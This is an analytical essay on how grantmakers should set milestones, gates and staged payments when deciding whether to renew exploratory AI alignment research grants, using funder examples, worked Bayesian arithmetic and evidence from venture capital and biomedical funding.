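# Choosing Continuation Milestones for Exploratory Alignment Research Grants

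## What does a grantmaker decide when an exploratory alignment grant runs out?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control as they become more capable. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI and funds research on it, asks how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them at all. Much of this work outside the AI companies depends on grants that last for a fixed time. When a grant runs out, the funder makes a continuation decision, choosing whether to renew, enlarge, redirect or end it.

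That choice is fairly easy when the grant paid for something an outsider can inspect, but much harder when the grant was for exploratory alignment research. Such research has an unproven central idea and may produce theory, definitions or negative results but no working method.

### What the money buys

In January 2024 the grant platform Manifund paid $190,000 towards a set of about 3,600 questions that test whether an AI model has hazardous knowledge about weapons and hacking. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), the set became a standard test in its subfield. Manifund could at least count the questions, but an exploratory grant produces nothing as easy to count. Its result may be a theorem, a definition or a finding that something does not work.

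The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. A theorem from this line of work might state, for a certain class of training problems, how likely training is to end in one kind of solution rather than another. The theorem could be correct but useless if real models fall outside that class, so the project includes tests at a meaningful scale.

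An exploratory grant might produce a definition. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to fund, includes work on inputs that make a model misbehave by accident, with no attacker involved. An accidental input could be defined as any input that someone gave a system in ordinary use without trying to make it misbehave, or as any text to which a language model assigns high probability. These definitions classify some inputs differently. An honest request full of odd spellings meets the first but may not meet the second, while a fluent attack meets only the second. A grant that settled the question would deliver a few lines of text or a formula, which would not by itself make any AI system behave better.

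The same guide also gives an example of a negative result. "Unlearning" methods try to make a model forget dangerous facts. Open Philanthropy wanted the facts to be unrecoverable even by an adversary who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It cited three papers which found that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. A grant that ended with this finding would have missed any target for a working method, but the finding would still have been a useful warning to developers not to rely on unlearning.

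### Who pays

Five funders recur in this field. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic one. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. (The figure of over $1 billion for 2025 in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers all its causes.) The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, chiefly for the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the 2025 round at $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI by the count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund expects $20 million to $40 million for 2026.

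Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, to grant at their own discretion. They gave $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The UK AI Security Institute leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. Its page on *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million for more than 60 projects in the first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, specialised in small, early and speculative grants. Its parent, EA Funds, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 totalling just under $35 million, which averages about $4 million a year and a little over $40,000 a grant.

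These totals show how large the budgets are, but they give little indication of how much money goes to unproven theory because none of them isolates exploratory alignment work. Coefficient Giving's total includes security and the training of new researchers, and Manifund's includes a feature film.

A grantee cannot assume that the funder or its programme will continue. The UK AI Security Institute first announced a second round for summer 2026 and now considers a similar programme unlikely this year, though it expects to run other academic grants. The Long-Term Future Fund is spending about $2.8 million of its remaining money on existing applications and other projects, and giving about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as it explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A researcher whose grant from either body runs out may have to explain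 the work from the beginning to someone new.

### Five things a funder can do

The funder can renew at the same size, which suits work that is going tolerably and does not need more people. It can also scale the grant by renewing at a substantially larger size. Funders do not always distinguish the two in their announcements. Coefficient Giving describes its latest grant to Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, as a renewal, but its size makes it a clear case of scaling. The grant is $68 million over three years, more than double Coefficient Giving's support over the previous four, so the yearly rate rose from under $8.5 million to nearly $23 million.

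A grantmaker can redirect the grant, keeping the people and changing the plan. Neuronpedia received $2,500 through Manifund in July 2023, when it was an idea for a game. It became open-source infrastructure for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and Manifund reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use it. A funder who judged the project in 2024 only by the game's success would have ended a good project. The grantee initiated this change, but a funder can also propose one.

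A fourth possibility is to extend the grant's end date without adding money, so the grantee can keep using what is unspent. This is often called a no-cost extension. It makes sense if a key hire arrived late or a proof is nearly finished, but it doesn't help a team that has already spent its budget on salaries.

Lastly, the funder can end the grant, perhaps with an exit grant, a final payment that gives the grantee time to find other money or close down properly. The grant also ends if the funder does nothing, and a theorist who needs an income takes another job. A funder that decides too slowly therefore has the same effect as one that chooses to end the grant, at least where no other funder steps in.

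### Milestones, gates and tranches

People use "milestone", "gate" and "tranche" loosely, but the differences matter when something unexpected happens. A milestone is a specified event or finding that the funder will look for by a set date. A gate is a review where the funder decides whether to give more money based on the evidence, including any milestones. A tranche is a part of the grant that the funder pays only if the grantee meets a condition.

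Suppose a funder promises two researchers $300,000 over two years to define "accidental input". The milestone is a written definition, by month 12, that sorts forty agreed test cases the way outside experts do. At month 12, the researchers have no definition, but they have proved that no definition of the kind they were looking for can sort all forty cases that way.

They have missed the milestone, and how freely the funder can respond to this evidence depends on the agreement. If the agreement contains only a milestone, the funder keeps paying and has learnt something for the decision at the end of year two. If it contains a gate in month 13, the funder reads the proof, asks somebody competent whether it is interesting, and can fund the second year on that basis. But if the second $150,000 is a tranche conditional on the milestone itself, the researchers do not get it unless both sides rewrite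 the agreement.

Gates and tranches both exist outside this invented case. The Research Council of Finland ties continued funding to a mid-term evaluation in its *2026 Finnish Centres of Excellence 2022–2029* call, which is a gate within an eight-year programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, which made up $9.71 million of its 2025 total, are close to tranches because they pay out only as other donors give. Their condition concerns fundraising, which shows that a conditional payment need not test the quality of the research.

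### Why funders pay in stages

A small first grant buys some research. It also buys information about whether to pay for more, along with the freedom to say no.

Suppose ten research ideas would each cost $1 million to pursue to the end, and one of them will turn out to be fruitful, but nobody knows which. Funding all ten outright costs $10 million. The funder could instead start by giving each idea $100,000, for a total of $1 million. If the results let it rule out six of the nine duds while keeping the good idea, finishing the remaining four costs another $3.6 million, so the same discovery costs $4.6 million. This saving depends on the early results showing which ideas to drop. If they reveal nothing, the funder can only drop ideas at random, and it will probably drop the good one.

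The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a quick version of this, paying some applicants a "Speculation Grant" before its evaluators finish their work and make a full recommendation. In 2025 the Eisenstat Research Program received a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a final recommendation of $593,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 in advance but a final recommendation of only $85,000. Across the round, such advances exceeded the final recommendations by $0.59 million, a modest price for speed. Both stages fall within a single grant round, though, so between them the fund learns mostly what its evaluators think and only a little about what the research has found.

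Timaeus, an alignment research group, went through a longer sequence of grants. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023 to get started. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 in 2025, made up of a $70,000 Speculation Grant and a $206,000 matching pledge. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. Manifund values its early stake at 53 times the original sum, treating the later grant much as an investor treats a rise in share price. That figure comes from a fundraising appeal built around selected successes, and it measures what another funder was willing to pay, not whether the research helps with alignment.

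Funding a project in stages has drawbacks. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and make plans, and it prefers to commit large sums from the start when its conviction is high. A senior researcher may well refuse to leave a secure post for six months of money and a promise to consider renewal. EA Funds, by contrast, says that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens at all, and it expects most grants from its new fund to return little or nothing. Both can be right, because a small first stage is useful only if someone will accept it.

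### Few judges and late results

One difficulty in every continuation decision of this kind is that few people can tell whether a conceptual result (a definition, a theorem, an argument or a new way of putting the problem) is any good. The manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure wrote that grantmakers rarely have "deep" models of an area without many years of prior experience in it. For that reason, the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the work themselves and only a minority of it making grants. In a field this small, such people know one another, and a reader replying to the announcement pointed out that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of those who chose them. Generalist funders also struggle to judge this work. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that its grants programme had turned down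 some good ideas because it could not evaluate them deeply enough.

Funders can organise expert review, but it takes time and effort. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, had its staff work with those applicants on their plans, and then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. To move faster, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the main investigator for a typical grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to set up an institute. Twelve days is long enough to judge a person's record, and there is little else to judge at the start of a grant. At renewal, somebody also has to read the results, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint.

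The other difficulty is that results take time to appear. In July 2023, Joseph Bloom received $25,000 through Manifund for six months of independent interpretability research. Manifund has given money through regrantors every year since 2023, but until 2026 it didn't think enough time had passed to see how any of the early grants had turned out. Even then, it looked mostly at organisations that had grown and tools that people had adopted, and those results appear sooner than evidence of a theory's value. A funder deciding whether to continue a six-month grant must do so years before even that evidence exists.

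A funder could manage slow results if it had plenty of experts to read unfinished work, and it could manage a shortage of experts if results came quickly enough to wait for. With slow results and few experts, it decides early, on the word of a few people, and can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is an unfruitful agenda that meets its milestone and gets more money. A false stop is a fruitful agenda that the funder ends because it missed a milestone. False passes eventually show up in the accounts, but false stops are nearly invisible because nobody sees what the researcher would have proved with more funding.

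## When does a milestone improve the decision?

The earlier example of ten research ideas assumed that the first results would never rule out the good one, but real milestones produce both false passes and false stops. Whether such an imperfect signal is worth having depends on what the funder would have done without it, and can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The value of a gate

When a first grant is about to run out, the funder needs three numbers. The prior chance, p, is the probability that the agenda is fruitful, before anyone looks at the milestone. The cost, c, is the price of the next stage. The value, V, is what a fruitful agenda would be worth to the funder after that stage, or roughly the most it would pay for the same results ready-made. The money already spent doesn't matter, because no decision can recover it.

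The next stage costs c and returns p × V on average, so funding it is worthwhile if p is greater than c/V, the break-even probability.

In an invented case, p is 10%, c is $2 million and V is $30 million. The break-even probability is 2/30, or 6.7%. Since p is higher, a funder with no further information should pay, for an average gain of 10% × $30 million − $2 million = $1.0 million per agenda.

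Now add a milestone that 60% of fruitful agendas meet and 20% of unfruitful ones meet. Out of 100 agendas, 10 are fruitful, of which 6 pass and 4 miss. The other 90 are unfruitful, of which 18 pass and 72 miss. So 24 agendas pass, and 6 of those are fruitful, which puts the chance of fruitfulness after a pass at 25%. Of the 76 that miss, only 4 are fruitful, or 5.3%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any prior chance:

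- chance after a pass = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.2(1 − p))
- chance after a miss = 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.8(1 − p))

The calculation is quicker in odds. A prior chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Fruitful agendas are three times as likely as unfruitful ones to pass the milestone, so a pass triples the prior odds to 3 to 9. They are half as likely to miss it, so a miss halves the prior odds to 1 to 18. The milestone's multipliers are the same whatever the funder's prior.

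After a miss, an agenda's chance of being fruitful is 5.3%, below the break-even 6.7%, so the funder should stop. If it continues only the agendas that pass, it spends $48 million on 24 of them and gets $180 million of value from the 6 fruitful ones. The net gain is $132 million, or $1.32 million for each of the 100 agendas. This is $0.32 million more per agenda than continuing all of them, before subtracting the cost of the gate itself. The gate saves $152 million on the 76 agendas that miss and gives up $120 million of value from the 4 fruitful ones among them.

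*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives a similar example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. An investor who had to commit the full amount up front would lose $1 million on average. But suppose an early test has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, which would raise the chance of success to 10%, and a bad result would mean the company is certain to fail. After a good result the investment is worth $89 million on average, so the investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9 million for the test. The gate makes it worthwhile to start a project that the investor should otherwise decline.

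A bad result on their test settles the matter, which is usually not true of an alignment milestone. A theorist who misses a milestone may still have a valuable idea, and if the possible payoff is large enough, that chance is a good reason to continue.

### When the funder should continue after a miss

If V rises to $50 million and everything else stays the same, the break-even probability falls to 4%. An agenda that misses its milestone still has a 5.3% chance of being fruitful, so the funder should continue after a miss as well as after a pass. The result is informative, but it doesn't change what the funder does, so the gate doesn't improve the decision.

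*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) models how investors fund start-ups in stages. It assumes that a start-up is not worth further money after a bad first result, because otherwise the investor would fund the second stage regardless of that result. A grantmaker can check whether a milestone would affect its decision by asking, before the grant begins, what it would do if the researchers missed it. If it would renew the grant at the same size after either result, it doesn't need the milestone to decide on renewal. Even if it would renew after a miss, the milestone might still be useful if a pass would lead it to increase the grant.

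A rigid agreement, under which the funder pays the next tranche only after a pass, can be worse than no gate. With V at $50 million, paying for every agenda is worth $3.0 million per agenda on average, but paying only after a pass is worth $2.52 million, so the condition costs the funder $0.48 million per agenda. A gate at which someone could read the evidence and continue funding despite a failed milestone would avoid that loss.

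With the other numbers unchanged, this milestone is useful only if V is between $8 million and $38 million. Below $8 million, the next stage isn't worth funding even after a pass, and above $38 million, it is worth funding even after a miss. The milestone adds the most value, $0.72 million, when V is $20 million, because without it the funder would have no reason to prefer continuing or stopping.

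The value of a fruitful agenda matters so much because the two mistakes have very different costs. A false pass wastes the $2 million next stage. In the original example, where V is $30 million, a false stop saves that $2 million but loses $30 million of value, so it costs $28 million, or 14 times as much. False passes are more common, at 18 per 100 agendas compared with 4 false stops, but the false stops cost $112 million in total and the false passes $36 million.

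This is a reason to prefer an easy milestone if the purpose is to decide which agendas to end. Suppose 90% of fruitful agendas and 50% of unfruitful ones would meet it. The gap between the two rates is still 40 percentage points. False passes rise from 18 to 45 per 100 agendas, but false stops fall from 4 to 1, and the gate adds $0.62 million per agenda, nearly twice as much as with the harder milestone. It adds $0.42 million even when V is $50 million, where the harder milestone was useless, because an agenda that misses the easy milestone has only a 2.2% chance of being fruitful.

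A very hard milestone has the opposite problem. If 30% of fruitful agendas and 2% of unfruitful ones would meet it, a pass raises the chance of fruitfulness to 62.5%, which might well justify scaling. But a miss lowers the chance only to 7.4%, which is still above the break-even 6.7%, so it doesn't justify stopping. "Prove the main conjecture within a year" is probably a milestone of this kind, since almost any agenda, good or bad, would likely miss it.

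### What the gate costs

The gate in the original example adds $320,000 per agenda before counting the cost of writing and reviewing the report. Suppose two researchers who together cost $150,000 a year spend a month writing it, for $12,500. Three reviewers who each spend four days on it, at $1,000 a day, add $12,000. The total is about $25,000, which is easy to justify when the gate adds $320,000.

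For small grants, a gate can cost more than it adds. Suppose all the stakes are divided by forty, so that the next stage costs $50,000, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, and a fruitful agenda is worth $750,000. With the same probabilities as before, the gate adds only $8,000, about a third of what the same review costs. A funder making grants of this size should either review them very lightly or skip the gate and fund a longer period at the start. The dollar cost also understates the burden of review if the few people who can judge the work have no time to spare.

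Gaps in salary can do much more harm than paperwork. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied American biomedical labs whose main grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) came up for renewal. It covered only grants that the NIH renewed, so none of the labs had failed its review. Even so, more than a fifth of these grants had a gap of over 30 days before the new money arrived. In labs with only one such grant, staff were 3 percentage points (almost 40%) more likely to no longer be working in the United States if there was a gap. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the additional people who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country.

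Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that labs struggle to cover even a brief interruption. Tham and colleagues found no effect in labs with several of these grants. Many independent alignment researchers are probably closer to the labs with only one, since they may have a single funder and no university to pay them during a gap.

The invented example gives a rough idea of how much such losses could reduce a gate's value. The gated policy is worth $1.32 million per agenda, compared with $1.0 million for promising both stages at the outset. That advantage disappears if 24% of the teams that pass break up before the next payment arrives. If a team has two members and the work ends when either leaves, an extra 3-point risk of leaving for each would cost about $0.08 million per agenda. The 6.1-point risk for junior researchers would cost about $0.16 million,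 half of what the gate adds. These estimates may be too low because the biomedical figures don't count people who took another job in the United States. But a funder can avoid most of the loss by holding its review early and paying on time.

The same 24% applies if a team passes and the funder has closed or run out of money. Venture capital has a similar problem. Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimates that about 40% of American venture-backed start-ups first funded between 2005 and 2015 closed even though they were worth continuing, and that half of those would have reached a sale or a stock-market listing with continued funding. These are false stops in effect, though the start-ups closed for lack of follow-on money rather than for missing a milestone. The figures come from a model that Parry fitted to funding histories, because nobody can observe what a closed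 company would have done. They are a good reason to think false stops could be common even in a large market with many investors, but they don't provide a rate for alignment grants.

A gate can also deter senior researchers who would have to leave a secure post, much as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect it to deter founders. If the researchers with the best alternatives stay away, p falls. In the example, a fall from 10% to 8% reduces the funder's gain from the gated policy to $0.98 million per agenda, slightly less than the gain from promising both stages to the original applicants.

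### When the guesses are wrong

The example so far assumes known values of p and V, but nobody knows them in practice. Even professional investors are poor at judging early prospects. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report a study of one large and successful venture capital firm, where the correlation between the partners' scores at the first investment and the eventual results was 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. Alignment grantmakers have fewer past cases to learn from and no sale price to check their judgments against, so there is little reason to expect their estimates of p to be better.

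The table changes one guess at a time and keeps the original milestone, which 60% of fruitful agendas and 20% of unfruitful ones meet. The last column compares paying only for agendas that meet the milestone with whichever is better, paying for every agenda or paying for none.

| Prior chance (p) | Value if fruitful (V) | Gain from paying for every agenda | Gain from paying only after a pass | What stopping after a miss adds |
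|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30M | $1.0M | $1.32M | $0.32M |
| 10% | $20M | $0 | $0.72M | $0.72M |
| 10% | $50M | $3.0M | $2.52M | −$0.48M |
| 5% | $30M | −$0.5M | $0.46M | $0.46M |
| 15% | $30M | $2.5M | $2.18M | −$0.32M |

With V at $30 million, stopping after a miss makes sense only if the prior chance is between 2.3% and 12.5%. That range is narrow, given that a grantmaker may have estimated the chance after a few conversations.

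A funder that is unsure of p can use its average estimate, such as 10% if it thinks 5% and 15% equally likely, because the gains rise linearly with p. Consistent bias is more harmful. An enthusiast who believes p is 15% when it is 5% will continue after every miss and lose $0.5 million per agenda, instead of gaining $0.46 million by stopping. A sceptic who believes p is 5% when it is 15% will stop after every miss and forgo $0.32 million. Without a gate, the sceptic would refuse every agenda and forgo $2.5 million, so the gate limits the loss from excessive pessimism.

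V is harder to guess. Someone who believes that an agenda could help prevent a catastrophe might value it at $300 million, or at almost any other figure. If the funder's budget is limited, c should be the value that the next stage's $2 million would produce elsewhere. Counting only the $2 million itself puts the break-even probability below 1%, which would seem to justify never stopping anything. But if the next-best use of that money would produce $20 million of value on the same generous scale, the break-even probability is 20/300, which is 6.7% again, and a miss is once more a reason to stop. A large V therefore justifies patience only if the agenda is unusually valuable compared with the others that the funder could support.

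The pass rates are guesses too. If the true rates were 50% for fruitful agendas and 30% for unfruitful ones, missing the milestone would lower the chance that an agenda is fruitful only from 10% to 7.4%, and the gate would be worthless with V at $30 million. The rates can also shift after the funder announces the milestone, because grantees may learn how to meet it without doing better research.

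Some simplifications make the gate look better than it is. The model assigns no value to an unfruitful agenda, though its negative results may save other researchers time. It also leaves out that a fruitful agenda may need longer to reach its milestone. Other simplifications make the gate look worse than it is. A false stop costs less than $28 million if another funder picks up the work, and a review may lead the funder to redirect an agenda that it would otherwise have ended or renewed unchanged.

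### Evidence from venture capital

Investors in start-ups have used staged payments for decades. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. It found that investors monitored firms more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more spending on research and development, and higher market values relative to the accounting value of their assets. An exploratory alignment grant has almost no tangible assets and is nearly all research, so a funder that copied this pattern would hold frequent reviews.

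A funder should be careful about copying this pattern, however. Gompers explains it by agency costs, the losses that arise when the person spending the money has different interests from the person providing it. A founder may keep a failing company going because they enjoy running it, and short funding rounds limit those losses. This reason for a gate differs from the one in the worked example, where the researchers are as uncertain as the funder. It applies to an alignment grant only if the researchers can tell that the agenda is failing and have a reason to hide it. Moreover, the study describes what investors did, and frequent monitoring could be common without being the best policy.

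Ewens and colleagues come closer to testing how the cost of early information affects investment. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, so a new web company no longer had to buy its own servers before it knew whether anyone wanted the product. Makers of drugs or semiconductors gained little from this. The researchers compared the two groups of industries before and after 2006, using data on 8,961 start-ups first funded between 2002 and 2010.

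In the industries that benefited, first investments became 15% to 27% smaller relative to those in other industries. The number of companies receiving a first investment rose from about 375 a year to over 700, compared with a rise from about 350 to about 450 elsewhere. Investors backed younger and less experienced founders and were less likely to invest again, and more of the companies failed. But the companies that did raise a second round increased in value by 15% to 20% more between rounds than comparable companies in other industries. This is consistent with investors taking on more long shots and dropping most of them, rather than simply choosing worse companies. Total funding for companies that survived three years or more did not change, so the main change was that investors held back more of the money until after the first results.

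Alignment research can resemble either kind of industry. If an idea needs only a few weeks of experiments on an existing model, a funder can pay for many such ideas and end most of them. A new mathematical framework may take years to produce results that distinguish a fruitful version from an unfruitful one, so both would pass a six-month gate at rates too similar for the gate to be useful. Ewens and colleagues warn that cheap early tests lead investors to favour work that gives quick answers, which reduces the share of investment going to complex technologies. A funder that put the same early gate on every grant could shift its portfolio in the same direction without deciding to.

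For such slow work, the alternative is to commit to both stages in advance. *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) models when an investor should do this. Commitment is more likely to make sense if the project would still have considerable value after a bad first result and if early termination would be especially costly for the founder. Both conditions could easily hold for a theorist who would have to leave a permanent post and whose first year will probably end without a theorem. In venture capital, the investor receives a larger share of the company in return for giving up the option to stop. A grantmaker gets no such compensation, so before agreeing to overlook a missed milestone, it has to be confident that it would have learned very little from the miss.

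## How long should a grant run before a lack of results counts against it?

A funder reviewing exploratory research will often find that it has not yet produced a theorem, a definition, or a proof that either is impossible. How much this should count against the agenda depends on how soon a fruitful agenda would have produced a result.

### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose that a fruitful agenda produces results at random moments, at an average rate of r a year, and that an unfruitful agenda never produces any. A fruitful agenda then has a chance of exp(−rt) of still being silent after t years, where exp is the exponential function. At one result a year, that chance is 37% after one year and 14% after two. If p is the prior chance of fruitfulness, Bayes' rule gives:

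- chance of fruitfulness after t silent years = p·exp(−rt) / (p·exp(−rt) + 1 − p)

After t years without a result, the funder's odds that the agenda is fruitful are the prior odds multiplied by exp(−rt), where r is the average number of results a fruitful agenda produces per year. The earlier prior of 10% gives starting odds of 1 to 9, and the earlier break-even probability of 6.7% corresponds to odds of 1 to 14. Committing to the next stage therefore stays worthwhile until exp(−rt) falls to 9/14, or 0.64, which happens when rt reaches 0.44. That takes about 2.2 years if a fruitful agenda produces a result every five years on average (r = 0.2), and about 5 months if it produces one a year (r = 1).

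| Pace of a fruitful agenda | Chance after 6 silent months | Chance after 12 silent months | Chance after 24 silent months | Silence until break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result a year | 6.3% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 5 months |
| One every two years | 8.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 11 months |
| One every five years | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 2.2 years |
| One every ten years | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 4.4 years |

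For an agenda at the five-year pace, a first year without results is almost no evidence against it. The chance of fruitfulness falls from 10% to 8.3%, and the funder should make the same decision at either figure. At one result a year, a first year without results lowers the chance to 3.9%, which is a good reason to stop. A 12-month review can therefore screen out experimental projects that should have found something by then, but not slow theoretical ones. A six-month review is barely useful even for the fast projects, because six months without results lowers their chance only to 6.3%, just below break-even.

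A funder can still use early reviews of slow work to check whether a planned hire arrived and whether the researchers are still working on the problem they proposed. It may also find an early success. At the five-year pace, 18% of fruitful agendas will have a result within a year, and the funder could scale those up at once, but it shouldn't treat the other 82% as failures.

Even when the funder is right to stop, it will lose a lot of good work, because at break-even 64% of fruitful agendas would still have produced no results, whatever their pace. The funder stops so early because its 10% prior was not far above the break-even probability of 6.7%. With a prior of 15%, it could wait 4.5 years at the slow pace and 11 months at the fast one. With a prior of 7%, it could wait only three months, even at the slow pace. People who disagree about how long to wait may actually be disagreeing about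 how promising the idea was at the start.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula leaves out running costs, the money that pays the researchers while the funder waits. Suppose the funder could hold back the $2 million for the next stage until a result appeared, and meanwhile pay a small team $150,000 a year. A result would be worth $28 million after subtracting the cost of that stage. At the five-year pace, another year of waiting is worth its cost as long as the chance that the work is fruitful is above 0.15/(0.2 × 28), or 2.7%. The chance would fall that far after seven years without a result. A team costing $500,000 a year would reach its limit in under eight months. Both time limits assume that a late result is worth as much as an early one, which is doubtful in alignment, where AI developers may need the answer by a certain time.

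The rate r is also unknown, and usually nobody has a record of similar agendas to estimate it from. The researchers probably have the best idea of it, but they have a reason to understate it. Suppose the funder thinks that a fruitful agenda is equally likely to produce one result a year or one every five years. It should then wait about ten months. After a year without results, it should put the chance of the slower pace at 69%, assuming that the agenda is fruitful at all. The lack of results is partly evidence that the work is slow, so each further month without results is weaker evidence against the agenda than the month before.

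A constant rate is also unrealistic. A theorist may need a year to learn the relevant mathematics before they can produce a theorem. In that case, the 2.2 years should start after that first year, for a total of 3.2 years.

Unfruitful agendas also produce papers and theorems, which a funder may not be able to distinguish from real progress. If unfruitful agendas produce such results at a rate of s a year, the funder should replace r in the exponent with r − s. With r at 0.2 and s at 0.1, the break-even time doubles to 4.4 years. A result also becomes less convincing, since it only doubles the odds that the agenda is fruitful instead of proving it. A lack of results is therefore weak evidence against an agenda when results are easy to fake or to mistake for real progress.

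### Why researchers need room to fail

A funder's deadline may also affect which projects researchers choose, which we have ignored so far. Someone who expects to lose their funding after a year without results may choose a different project, such as a small extension of a known method that is almost certain to produce a paper.

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice with an agent who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. The agent can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method at first seems less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but seems more likely to after one success. An agent who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds, and switches to the conventional method if it fails.

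Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 40% chance at first, rising to 80% after a success. These figures are invented, but they fit Manso's assumptions. Over two periods, an agent who always uses the conventional method can expect 1.00 successes, and one who explores can expect 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.02. Exploring is slightly better because the agent learns from the first period which method to use in the second.

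Now suppose the funder ends the grant after a first-period failure. The conventional method yields 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75 expected successes, while exploring yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.72. An agent who wants as many successes as possible should now use the conventional method. The funder sees more first-period successes than before and may conclude that its strict policy is working.

Manso works out the cheapest pay scheme that would make the agent explore when the funder can see results but not the agent's method. It pays nothing for an early success, because paying for one would favour the conventional method. It pays well for two successes in a row, and it can even pay for an early failure. The reward should go to whichever outcome is the better sign that the agent explored. In the invented case, an early failure is 1.2 times as likely under the new method as under the conventional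 one, and two successes are 1.28 times as likely, so rewarding two successes is cheaper. If the new method were less likely to succeed, the early failure could be the better sign.

Oddly, this means someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Even someone who fails twice may earn more than someone who succeeds only at first.

A funder can't get the same effect from a series of short contracts. If it can only make promises about the current period, it must reward either early success, which favours the conventional method, or early failure, which favours shirking. Manso shows that short contracts make exploration more expensive to fund, and impossible unless the new method takes little enough effort from the agent. A researcher funded by one-year grants is in much the same position, unless they can trust the funder to overlook a bad year.

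In the model, threatening to stop funding helps if the main danger is that the agent won't work. The threat does harm if the agent would work hard but switch to a safe project, and the funder may then do better to continue even when stopping would save money at that point. Exploratory alignment researchers seem more likely to play safe than to do nothing, since many could earn more elsewhere, but a funder should judge this case by case.

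Manso still considers feedback essential for exploration, because the agent has to know whether the new method failed before deciding what to do next. The feedback must carry no penalty. This suggests that a grantmaker should have an expert discuss the work with the researchers in reviews that don't determine whether they get the next payment.

A funder needs to do more than announce that it tolerates failure. Manso recounts how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and expected 30% of the experiments to fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team was trying to sell itself to the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted."

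The model does not account for a funder that reads drafts. Such a funder can see roughly which method the researchers are using, so it has less need to infer this from their failures. Manso also allows that a big enough early success may deserve a reward. A major theorem in the first year would be a good reason to increase a grant at once, since safe work would be unlikely to have produced it.

### Evidence from biomedical research

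Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for these effects in biomedical research. Their 2011 paper, *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with scientists who relied on NIH grants. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years and usually renewed them at least once. It let them change direction freely, and if it didn't renew them, it phased out their funding over two years. A standard NIH grant paid for a particular project for three to five years, and the funding stopped if the NIH declined to renew it.

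HHMI picks outstanding people, so the researchers compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, rather than with average NIH grantees. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records made an HHMI appointment more likely. They also compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

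After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Their research also moved towards new topics.

The obvious objection is that HHMI's judges may have used interviews and private opinions to pick people who were about to do their best work. Weighting by past papers can't rule this out, because that information doesn't appear in a publication record. Azoulay and colleagues pointed to the flops in reply, because scientists who were just getting better should have fewer of them. But the HHMI investigators had 35% more flops and published 39% more papers overall, so the share of flops hardly changed. The flops are therefore weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first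 appear.

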